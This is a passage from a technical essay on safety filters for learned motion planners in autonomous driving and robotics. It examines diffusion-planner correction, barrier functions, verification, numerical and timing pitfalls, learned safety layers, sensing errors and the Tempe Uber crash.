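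Next, a tracking controller follows the planned waypoints in a model of the car and produces a nominal steering command and speed. The filter keeps the steering. With the steering fixed, Ku and Lyu write the rate of change of the barrier function as $\dot h_j = c_j v$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $c_j$ is the change in clearance per metre driven. If $c_j$ is negative, the car is approaching the neighbour, and the barrier condition becomes a cap on speed:

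$$v \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(h_j)}{|c_j|} .$$

The corrected speed is the lower of the nominal speed and the lowest cap. The program moves the model car forward by one time step at the corrected speed and repeats the calculation to the end of the plan. This produces a complete simulated drive, which Ku and Lyu call the rollout.

The program applies the correction in every denoising step. The network estimates the finished trajectory from the current noisy one. The filter corrects this estimate, and the program adds back the amount of noise needed for the next step. The network therefore continues from a trajectory that includes the correction and can adapt the rest of the plan to it. To avoid unnecessary braking, the filter considers only neighbours that the network predicts will come close to the car. Once the filter includes a neighbour, it keeps it for all remaining denoising steps.

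### Results on the hardest nuPlan scenarios

Ku and Lyu tested the method on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios. They compared several ways of making the base planner safer in the 68 scenarios where it collides, about 7% of the total. The composite score runs from 0 to 1 and also covers progress, traffic rules and comfort.

| Method | Collision rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 100% | 0.00 |
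| Classifier guidance | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser (three versions) | 78.57–88.57% | 0.07–0.15 |
| Predictive control with barrier constraints | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser without the tracking controller | 21.32% | 0.30 |
| PC-Diffuser, corrected only in the last step | 16.91% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

SafeDiffuser collided slightly more often than classifier guidance, even though only SafeDiffuser has a proof. This fits the argument that a guarantee about denoising steps is little evidence of safe driving. Predictive control with barrier constraints does use a vehicle model, but it may also change the path. In one scenario from Ku and Lyu, it avoided the traffic by swerving into the oncoming lane.

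PC-Diffuser raised the composite score on all of Val14 from 0.83 to 0.88. Most of the gain comes from the scenarios in the table, since an increase from 0 to 0.59 on 7% of the set adds about 0.04 to the average. The average score on the other scenarios therefore changed little, which is reassuring because a cautious filter could easily have lowered it. On Test14-hard, a separate set of 280 difficult scenarios, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

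The full method takes five times as long as the base planner and produces two plans per second, so a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between plans. Correcting only in the last denoising step takes 1.5 times as long as the base planner and achieves about 93% of the full method's reduction in collisions. Repeating the correction may not be worth the delay on a real car, where an old plan is itself a hazard.

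### Why a filter with a safety theorem still collides

Ku and Lyu prove that a car whose speed always satisfies the caps stays in the safe set. They attribute the remaining collisions to the simulated traffic, which they say sometimes swarms the car from all directions and makes a collision unavoidable. The traffic in nuPlan is unrealistic, because simulated cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust only their speed, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. But the proof also has gaps that could allow collisions even in realistic traffic.

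One gap in the proof that a permitted speed always exists is that it leaves out braking limits. The proof relies on the fact that a stationary car satisfies every cap, but a moving car can't stop instantly. Ku and Lyu first state the correction as a choice among the accelerations the car can deliver, but the version their program solves chooses a speed and then calculates the acceleration without limiting it.

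In the running example, with $\alpha(h) = h$ per second and no extra margin, the speed cap in m/s equals the gap in metres. A car travelling at 15 m/s gets no correction until the gap shrinks to 15 m. It needs 18.75 m to stop, so even if it then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s. This cap is equivalent to the earlier rule $d - v \ge 0$, which can require more braking than the brakes can deliver. Using $\alpha(h) = 0.4h$ would keep the required braking within 6 m/s², but the car could then drive at 15 m/s only with 37.5 m clear ahead, twice its stopping distance.

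The other gap is that Ku and Lyu's formula ignores the motion of other vehicles. The clearance changes when either vehicle moves, so the full derivative is $\dot h_j = c_j v + m_j$, where $m_j$ is the neighbour's contribution, which the formula leaves out. Suppose an oncoming car is 20 m away and approaching at 10 m/s. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the filter allows speeds up to 20 m/s, but the full condition allows only 10 m/s. Once the cars are less than 10 m apart, even stopping the filtered car does not satisfy the full condition.

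The rollout reduces this second problem because it moves each neighbour along its predicted path and recalculates the clearance at every time step. The filter therefore reacts to an approaching car, but later than it should. The predicted paths also come from the diffusion planner's own network, so if the network wrongly predicts that a neighbour will keep its distance, that neighbour may impose no cap.

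Ku and Lyu's program also contains slack variables. According to the theorem, a speed of zero satisfies all the caps whenever the clearance is positive, so slack should be unnecessary. They report that slack is active less often as denoising proceeds. An active slack variable means either that the rollout has already left the safe set or that the solver has allowed a violation to stay closer to the nominal speed. The theorem covers neither case. It also requires a unique pair of closest points on the two vehicles, which cars side by side in parallel lanes do not have.

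The collision rates themselves provide a further clue. The 10.29% corresponds to 7 of 68 scenarios, but 16.91% and 21.32% correspond to 11.5 and 14.5. Half a collision makes sense only as a score, and nuPlan's score for at-fault collisions can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The published rates therefore probably count only collisions for which the simulator blames the car. (The rates for the competing methods fit 70 scenarios rather than 68, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.)

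Under the rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which follow nuPlan's, a collision is not a car's fault if the car is stationary when another vehicle hits it, and usually not if it is hit from behind. But any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts as the car's fault. If Ku and Lyu used such rules, their count favours a filter that can only slow the car. The rules would also weaken their explanation, because most collisions caused by traffic swarming around a stopped car would not count. Without a description of the seven collisions, we can't tell how many came from the simulator and how many from the gaps in the proof. Repeating those scenarios with a braking limit and the neighbours' motion included would help separate the two.

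### Keeping a verified stop on the planned path

Work on robot arms shows how to close both gaps while still following the planned path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) filter diffusion policies, which generate short sequences of arm movements. Their program first computes a trajectory through the whole sequence that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. It then adds a stop along the same path and checks the combined motion against every position a nearby person could reach in that time. As in Pek and Althoff's fail-safe driving, the arm carries out the last verified stop whenever a new check fails.

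The stop is within the arm's real braking ability, and the check accounts for the person's movement. The proof still relies on assumed bounds for the arm's tracking error, the measurement error, and the person's speed and acceleration.

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm in sorting, handover and feeding tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and policy. Without the filter, the arm completed the task in 79% of runs on average but broke a safety limit in every run. With the filter, it completed the task in 80% of runs and never broke a limit. Some limits allow contact, as in the handover task, where the gripper may touch a person's hand if the energy of the impact stays below 0.265 joules, or 0.014 joules if the hand could get trapped.

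The experiments also support Ku and Lyu's decision to preserve the path. In the sorting task, the arm completed 43% of runs with a barrier-function filter that pushed it away from the person, compared with 80% with the filter that slowed it down. The pushes moved the arm into positions missing from the training data, and the policy often failed to recover. Stopping could cause a similar problem, as it did for the drone that got stuck in the maze. Römer and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the policy images and joint angles but no speeds, so stopping the arm does not make the policy's inputs unusual.

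Ku and Lyu object to filters that fall back on emergency braking because a car that stops in a junction may be dangerous, even though a stationary robot arm is usually harmless. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, address this by requiring each fail-safe trajectory to end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. Their program replaces the learned trajectory with the closest safe one, using the positions that other road users could reach while obeying traffic rules. They tested it in simulation on recorded motorway traffic. The calculation uses a simplified model of the car, and they say engineers should check with recorded data that the model covers everything the real vehicle can do.

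### Certifying the controller that follows the plan

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) verifies the tracking controller instead of correcting the plan. The planner may have millions of parameters, but its output is a fixed list of numbers. A neural network of no more than 100 neurons, small enough to verify, tracks this plan. The authors' program calculates bounds on every state the robot could reach over 100 time steps, for all starting positions in a small box and all disturbances up to a given size. If these bounds avoid the obstacles and end at the goal, the certificate covers the executed motion, including tracking errors.

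For a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 generated plans were safe without feedback and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. All the plans that passed verification were proven safe. Simulation alone may miss rare collisions. In another test, a million random runs of one plan produced only seven collisions, so a smaller test could easily have found none. The danger was clear immediately from the calculated bounds, which overlapped the obstacle.

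The calculation took between 52 seconds and 36 minutes per plan, depending on the robot and its model, which is far too slow to run while driving. Nath and colleagues therefore prepare a library of certified plans in advance. During operation, the planner proposes a new plan, and the robot follows the plan in the library that is most similar to it.

They also prove how large the library should be when there are no disturbances. If the planner produces plans close enough to the current proposal with probability $p$, then a library built from

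$$C \;\ge\; \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p}$$

random plans contains a close match with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a manoeuvre that the planner proposes 1% of the time, a 95% chance of a match requires 300 plans, or about eight hours of computation at 100 seconds each. This is practical for a robot in a fixed workspace. Traffic would require many more plans, because the right manoeuvre depends on the road and on every nearby vehicle, and the experiments used only fixed obstacles.

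### A fallback layer on public roads

An earlier system, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), combined a learned planner with a trajectory filter on a real car. The team, at Toyota's self-driving subsidiary Woven Planet, trained the planner on 300 hours of human driving. Its network outputs changes in acceleration and path curvature, which a vehicle model converts into a physically plausible trajectory. A rule-based layer then checks the trajectory for traffic violations, excessive forces and collisions with the predicted positions of other road users. If a check fails, the layer generates alternatives, such as keeping a set distance or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and selects the remaining one closest to the network's trajectory, which amounts to projection onto a short list instead of a continuous set.

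In simulation, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, where a collision meant coming within 5 cm of another road user, an obstacle or the road boundary. Harsh braking also fell, from 313 to 24 events, probably because the layer rejected abrupt plans. However, instances of the car driving too passively rose from 214 to 277 per 1,000 miles.

In one of the remaining failures described by Vitelli and colleagues, the network had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not restore a comfortable distance. They explain that the layer did not limit how close the car could get to the lane boundary and did not fully allow for prediction errors. Passing the checks therefore did not ensure recursive feasibility.

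The car also drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. The drive showed that the planner and fallback layer together could handle real traffic, including merging and yielding to pedestrians. It is weak evidence about collisions, because even at the simulated rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a drive of that length would produce only about 0.7 collisions on average.

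## Which properties of the network's outputs must be checked separately

In a filtered planner, a neural network can make the proposal that the projection corrects, or it can supply some of the limits that the projection enforces, for example by forecasting where another car will go. A bad proposal reduces progress or comfort, but the projection can make it safe if it is a usable number and arrives on time. The projection enforces limits even when they are wrong, so a bad limit can cause a crash.

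### Proposals that are not usable numbers

Computers store the result of an undefined calculation, such as 0 divided by 0, as a special value called "not a number", or NaN. A network can output NaN when a value inside it grows too large to store. Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number is false. Suppose the program in the running example corrects the acceleration $a$ only if $a > 0.54$. When $a$ is NaN, the test is false, so the program sends NaN to the actuators.

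Engineers can prevent this by reversing the test, so that the program accepts a proposal only if $a \le 0.54$. This test is also false for NaN, so the program rejects NaN. It can't then project the proposal, because no permitted output is nearest to NaN. Infinite proposals cause a similar problem, because the projection formula would subtract infinity from infinity, which gives NaN. The program should therefore first check that the proposal is finite, and start the backup manoeuvre if it isn't. Some compiler settings speed up calculations by assuming that NaN never occurs. These settings can remove the check, so engineers must switch them off.

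Very large finite numbers are also dangerous. Near $10^9$, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart. Suppose the speed limit is 40 km/h and a faulty network outputs a target speed of $10^9$ km/h. The projection should subtract the excess of 999,999,960 and return 40 km/h. But the excess rounds to 999,999,936, the nearest number the format can store, so the projection returns 64 km/h. The same error can cancel emergency braking. If acceleration must be at most −6 m/s² and the network outputs $10^9$ m/s², the excess rounds to $10^9$ and the projection returns an acceleration of 0.

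A range check before the projection solves this. If the program rejects accelerations above 20 m/s² in either direction, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers in the remaining range are at most 0.000002 m/s² apart. Switching to 64-bit numbers instead would leave the same problem at larger values, because consecutive numbers near $10^{18}$ are 128 apart.

A unit error is worse after the projection than before it. If the network outputs km/h and the filter reads the number as m/s, the car may drive at an odd speed, but the corrected number still satisfies the limits. If the filter works in m/s² and the next controller reads the number as multiples of g, a permitted 0.54 m/s² becomes 5.3 m/s². A range check can't detect this, because 0.54 is plausible in both units. It also can't detect a coordinate frame with left and right swapped. Engineers have to test the whole chain from the filter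 to the wheels before deployment. For trajectories, the program can also check that the first point matches the car's measured position and heading.

### Proposals that arrive late

The limit of 0.54 m/s² assumes a new correction every 0.5 s. If the next correction is half a second late and the car holds 0.54 m/s² in the meantime, it will hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s even if it then brakes fully. A timer must therefore start the backup manoeuvre as soon as 0.5 s pass without a new correction.

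Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, propose a "time safeguard" of this kind. A supervisor program runs on its own small computer, separate from the planner. If $t$ is the current time and $t_{\text{recv}}$ the time at which the last valid trajectory arrived, the supervisor requires

$$t - t_{\text{recv}} \;\le\; T_{\max} .$$

A timing check issues a negative verdict if the planner's output doesn't arrive in time, whether the planner has crashed, the hardware has failed or the calculation is slow. The cited maximum response time in safety benchmarks for autonomous vehicles is 100 ms, compared with 700 to 1,500 ms for human perception and reaction.

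When a trajectory arrives in time, the supervisor checks whether the car could physically follow it. For example, the curvature may not exceed $\tan(\delta_{\max})/L$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest steering angle and $L$ the wheelbase. On an 800 MHz automotive processor, these checks took 1.10 ms on average and 1.20 ms at most. A much faster desktop system averaged 0.17 ms but once took 1.53 ms. The automotive processor is the better choice because a safety argument depends on the longest check time.

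The prototype does not yet check for collisions, and Moller and colleagues had not finished the fallback for rejected trajectories. The timing condition measures when a trajectory arrived rather than when the sensors recorded the scene, so a planner that keeps resending an old trajectory would pass. If each trajectory carries the time of its sensor data, the supervisor can check the age of that data instead.

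### Limits that come from a network

Suppose a network forecasts that the vehicle ahead will roll at least another 6.25 m, which raises the acceleration limit to 4.7 m/s², as in the earlier example. If that vehicle doesn't move any further, a car that accelerates at 4.7 m/s² for one cycle will hit it at about 8.6 m/s, even if the car then brakes fully.

The guarantee survives if engineers know how wrong the network can be. Let the true limit be $a \cdot y \le b$ and the network's estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$. If their errors never exceed $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_b$, and no output is longer than $Y$, it is enough to enforce

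$$\hat a \cdot y \;\le\; \hat b - \epsilon_b - \epsilon_a Y ,$$

because $a \cdot y$ and $\hat a \cdot y$ differ by at most $\epsilon_a Y$. The difficulty is that this requires worst-case errors, whereas training and testing mostly measure average ones. Calibrated margins, which hold with a chosen probability, are a weaker substitute.

Another option is to use forecasts only to tighten the limits. The program first computes limits from everything the other vehicle could do, as Pek and Althoff's program does for all legal movements, and then adds stricter ones based on the forecast. A wrong forecast can make the car too cautious but can't weaken the original guarantee, as long as the program drops the extra limits whenever they would leave no permitted output. However, the car can't use the 4.7 m/s² that a correct forecast would have allowed.

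### A safety layer learned from data

Sometimes nobody has a formula for the limits. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn them from data instead. A "safety signal" $c$ is a measured quantity that must stay at or below a limit $C$, such as a temperature. Their model predicts its value one step ahead:

$$c(s') \;\approx\; c(s) + g(s) \cdot a .$$

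Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next state, $a$ the action and $g(s)$ the output of a small network. The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action. The requirement $c(s') \le C$ therefore becomes the linear limit $g(s) \cdot a \le C - c(s)$, so the projection formula for a single limit can correct the action.

Dalal and colleagues trained $g$ on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and then added the layer to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent moved a ball inside a bounded region in two tasks and steered a spaceship between walls in the other two. Across ten training runs per task, the agent with the layer never broke a limit during evaluation. Penalising the agent for approaching the boundary didn't prevent every violation, and in the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned to reach its target.

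A generous margin contributed to this result. The ball only had to stay between 0 and 1, but the layer began to correct it outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, which left room for inertia and model errors.

The learned limits are only estimates, because training minimises the average squared error. In the running example, each extra 1 m/s² adds about 1.375 m to the distance the car needs. If a network estimated 1.2 m instead, the limit would rise from 0.545 to 0.625 m/s², and the car would hit the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s.

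Low error on test data doesn't guarantee a better safety layer. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action throughout each training episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the layer worked less well. They attribute this to a lack of exploration in the data. If the action never changes within an episode, a network can probably predict the next position without learning what a different action would do.

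The formula also assumes that at most one limit affects the correction. It computes a correction for each limit and applies only the largest, so the earlier proposal $(2, 3)$ would still break the combined limit after correction. Because the model predicts only one step ahead, nothing ensures that a permitted action will exist later.

The method did much worse in simulated driving. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, tested it on a car with a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, and the car broke the limit about 76 times per episode of up to 500 steps. They blame errors in the linear model and the short-sighted correction. Their safety signal is probably another cause, because it was 0 when the car was safe and 1 when it wasn't, so it didn't change as the car approached the limit. Dalal and colleagues used distances that change smoothly.

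### Barrier functions learned from recordings

A learned barrier function can look further ahead. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, train one on recorded driving or robot data, without a model of the dynamics. They start from a function $\ell(x)$ that is negative in failed states, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum. This function doesn't show whether the vehicle can still stop, so they train the barrier function $B$ to satisfy

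$$B(x_t) = \min\left\{ \ell(x_t),\; \max_{u} B(x_{t+1}) \right\} .$$

A state's safety is the lower of two values, its own distance from a collision and the safety of the best state that can follow it. Applying this rule repeatedly also identifies the earlier states in which a collision has already become unavoidable.

The recordings contain only the action the driver took, which may not have been the best one. Tayal and colleagues therefore penalise values of $B$ more heavily when they are too low than when they are too high. This pushes $B$ towards the best outcomes in the data without guessing about actions nobody tried. If the penalty is too lopsided, a few lucky recordings can make $B$ too high.

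The filter also needs a model of the vehicle's dynamics, which a second network learns, to turn $B$ into a limit on the control. In simulated obstacle avoidance, a planner that imitated the recordings was safe in 48.9% of episodes without the filter and 98.3% with it. Using the true dynamics in the filter raised this to 99.5%, so the remaining failures must have other causes, such as errors in $B$. Tayal and colleagues say that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

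### When a safety layer may use machine-learned information

According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learned information, which can make the layer too cautious. In the design the paper builds on, a network drives the car, while a separate layer detects obstacles with a provable lidar method and brakes if the network misses one. Without lane information, the layer also brakes for harmless obstacles in the next lane.

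One proposal would relax the ban under certain conditions. It uses a dependency graph with a node for each function in the driving system and an arrow from one function to another wherever an error in the first can cause an error in the second. The safety layer backs up the network's obstacle detector. Whether the layer may use another function depends on how that function is connected to the detector in the graph.

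| Connection to the network's obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no chain of arrows in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: feeds the detector | Preprocessing of sensor data | No, because one error could disable both detectors |
| Downstream: depends on the detector | Refinement of detected obstacles | No, because it could create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

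Bansal and colleagues prove that using an independent function preserves the original guarantee, which covers only failures of the obstacle detector, not lane errors. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like a car with faulty brakes.

The risk does rise when both functions fail together. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error leads to unsafe driving directly, $f_2$ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both functions fail, the probability of unsafe driving is

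$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no safety layer:}\quad & f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2 \\
\text{safety layer without lane information:}\quad & f_1 \\
\text{safety layer with lane information:}\quad & f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3 .
\end{aligned}$$

With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, these are 92%, 20% and 56%. The added risk is marginal only if $f_3$ is small or joint failures are rare, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as marginal.

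Joint failures may not be rare, because the definition of independence allows two functions to depend on a common third one. In the driving tests, a single end-to-end network supplies both the lanes and the obstacles. An error in their shared computation could corrupt both outputs and reach the safety layer through the lanes, a path of the kind that the ban on upstream functions is meant to exclude. If each function fails once in 1,000 frames, both fail together once in a million frames when the failures are statistically independent, but about once in 2,000 when half of the failures have a common cause.

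Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA with ten runs per condition. They simulated missed obstacles by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time, and the safety layer always stopped the car. With an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car completed one run out of ten when the layer had no lane information and seven when it did. The layer then usually released the throttle instead of braking. The tests never included an error in the lane information, so they measure its benefit but not its risk. The obstacles were also all stationary, and the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

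The safety layer can also send the planner the limits that its proposal broke, and brake only if the new proposal is also unsafe. Bansal and colleagues tested this separately in nuPlan, because the network in CARLA can't accept such limits. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane.

### What verification can prove about these components

A proof can replace the missing error bound if the component is small and its task has a precise mathematical description. Barrier functions have such a description. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a tool must prove about a learned function $B$. Every state with $B(x) \ge 0$ must be safe, and in each of these states some control within the actuator limits must satisfy the barrier condition.

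For the hand-made function $h = d - v^2/12$, this takes one line, because full braking leaves $h$ unchanged. For a network, the tool must bound both the output and its gradient, which is a product of terms from every layer. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small regions and compute linear bounds in each. Products are not linear, but if $p \ge \underline p$ and $q \ge \underline q$, then $(p - \underline p)(q - \underline q) \ge 0$, which gives the linear lower bound

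$$pq \;\ge\; \underline p\,q + \underline q\,p - \underline p\,\underline q .$$

If the bounds are too loose to prove the condition in a region, the program divides that region further. This method handles larger networks than earlier methods based on general-purpose logic solvers, but it still needs more computation as the network's size and the number of state variables grow.

The table gives the winning tool's results in the 2026 verification competition, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

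| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems, over a whole state space of 2 to 6 variables | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, over ranges of 5 inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, for pixel changes to a given image | About 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, for pixel changes to a given image | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
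| A large image classifier, for pixel changes to a given image | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The safety certificates are the closest to a learned barrier function. For each task, the benchmark includes one network from initial training and another after fine-tuning. Proofs and refutations are evenly split, which suggests that fine-tuning determined whether a network passed, although Ladner and colleagues don't say which networks failed. Derajić learns barrier candidates for systems with up to 13 state variables, more than twice as many as the largest system in the benchmark has.

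The traffic-sign result matters for limits that come from perception, such as a speed limit supplied by a network that reads signs. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36.

Verification tools also make mistakes. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. On a set of 50 cruise control properties, the winner proved 34 and refuted 16, while two other tools refuted 17, so their results conflicted on at least one property. The organisers did not penalise any of the tools, probably because the disputed counterexample was valid only within the permitted rounding error of $10^{-4}$. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

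Forecasts and lane edges are harder to verify because their correctness depends on the world outside the network. A tool could prove that a network never forecasts an acceleration beyond what a car can achieve, but it can't prove that the other driver will follow the forecast. Nobody has a formula that gives the correct lane edges for every camera image. Engineers have to measure the errors in both outputs on real roads, and the resulting margins apply only to similar conditions.

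## Which properties of the sensing must be checked separately

The certificate needs separate evidence about the sensing. If the sensors miss a parked lorry, no row of $A(x)y \le b(x)$ represents the lorry, and the car can hit it even though the projection works correctly.

### What the limits need from the sensors

The sensing must report the position and speed of every obstacle that could matter, as well as the car's own speed and location on the map. Each value must be accurate to within a stated bound and no older than a stated age. The car also needs a rule for space that its sensors cannot see.

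The table shows how errors affect the running example, in which the car travels at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 27 m away.

| Error in the sensing | Acceleration limit the filter applies (m/s²) | Limit the car needs (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors miss the obstacle | None | 0.54 |
| Stationary obstacle appears to move away at 10 m/s | 4.7 | 0.54 |
| True gap is 26 m | 0.54 | −0.18 |
| Car's true speed is 15.5 m/s | 0.54 | −0.55 |
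| Measured gap is 0.1 s out of date | 0.54 | −0.55 |
| Car is 1 m further along the map than it calculates, and the "obstacle" is a mapped stop line | 0.54 | −0.18 |

If the gap is overestimated by one metre, the car is allowed to accelerate when it must brake. If the car accelerates at 0.54 m/s² for one cycle when the true gap is 26 m, it will hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s even if it then brakes fully.

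When a car estimates its distance from an obstacle, only overestimates are dangerous. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* that an underestimate makes the car drive worse but does not cause it to hit the obstacle, whereas an overestimate invalidates every decision that relies on it. They therefore require a strict bound on overestimation. They also show that a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it.

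### Detection without a limit: the Tempe crash

After the sensors detect an obstacle, the software must still turn the detection into a limit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a case in which this failed. Its *Highway Accident Report* describes how an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB reconstructed how the software interpreted her from then on.

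| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
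| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

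The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The safety operator had been streaming a television show, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, which was enough room to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so it needed about 42 m to stop. It had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact at the latest, but no predicted path crossed the car's own until 1.5 seconds before. A projection based on these predictions would also have received its limit too late.

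The software reported no sensor failures, and the car continually checked its location by matching sensor data to a recorded map. But the system did not bound what the detected object, a woman crossing the road, might do next. Pek and Althoff's method would compute the positions she could reach, but it starts by assuming that people obey traffic rules, and she was crossing illegally. The method would have helped only if it had dropped that assumption once she was in the road.

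Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car also had a simpler safeguard, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

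### Subtracting a known error

Engineers can subtract a margin for sensing errors of known size, as they can for limits that come from a network. If the measured gap $\hat d$ can exceed the true gap by at most $\epsilon$, the stopping-distance rule uses $\hat d - \epsilon$ as the gap.

More generally, if $A$ is known exactly and $b(x)$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of error in $x$, it is enough to enforce $Ay \le b(\hat x) - \ell\epsilon$, where $\hat x$ is the measured situation.

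Each metre of $\epsilon$ lowers the acceleration limit in the example by about 0.73 m/s². The margins for different errors add up. If the measured gap may be 1 m too long, the data 0.1 s old and the car's measured speed 0.5 m/s too low, the limit falls from 0.54 to −2.4 m/s², so the car would have to brake firmly when it could accelerate with perfect sensing.

In practice, a car with larger margins would slow down earlier. The highest constant speed at which it can still stop within a distance $D$ is

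$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(B\rho)^2 + 2BD} - B\rho ,$$

where $B$ is the braking rate and $\rho$ the time before braking starts. With $B = 6$ m/s² and $\rho = 0.5$ s, a clear distance of 27 m allows 15.2 m/s. The one-metre margin reduces this to 14.9 m/s, and all three margins together reduce it to 13.9 m/s, about 9% less than with perfect sensing.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add such a margin to the barrier condition:

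$$\nabla h \cdot f(\hat x) + \nabla h \cdot g(\hat x)\,u + \alpha(h(\hat x)) \;\ge\; \epsilon\,\big(\ell_1 + \ell_2 \lVert u \rVert\big) .$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the whole estimated state. The constant $\ell_1$ bounds how fast the terms without $u$ can change with the state, and $\ell_2$ does the same for the factor multiplying $u$. For the earlier function $h = d - v^2/12$ with $\gamma = 2$ per second, a 1 m error in the gap alone lowers the acceleration limit from 0.6 to −0.2 m/s².

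The term $\lVert u \rVert$ appears because an error in the state also makes the effect of the control uncertain, and larger controls magnify that uncertainty. With several controls, this term gives the permitted set a curved boundary, so the projection is no longer a QP, but it is still a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Engineers can instead keep the limits linear by replacing $\lVert u \rVert$ with the largest value the actuators allow, which makes the filter more cautious.

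The method needs a valid error bound at every state. Dean and colleagues suggest one of the form $Lr + \sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples within distance $r$ of the current state, and $L$ and $\sigma$ are constants. Quadrupling the number of nearby examples halves the second term. They connect this form to a high-probability bound for one class of regression models, but it is not a general result about neural networks.

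In a simulation, a Segway used camera images to estimate its position and tilt. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the robust filter, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, kept it inside. The margin helped, but the theorem did not strictly cover the robust run because the largest error was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed bound.

Dean and colleagues also assume that a single measurement determines the full state. This assumption fails when something blocks the view. For example, a camera image of a van looks the same whether or not a child is standing behind it.

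### Proving that a detector cannot miss an obstacle

An error margin does not help if the sensors miss an obstacle entirely. Bansal and colleagues therefore analyse an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of a neural network, and prove that it must detect an obstacle under certain conditions.

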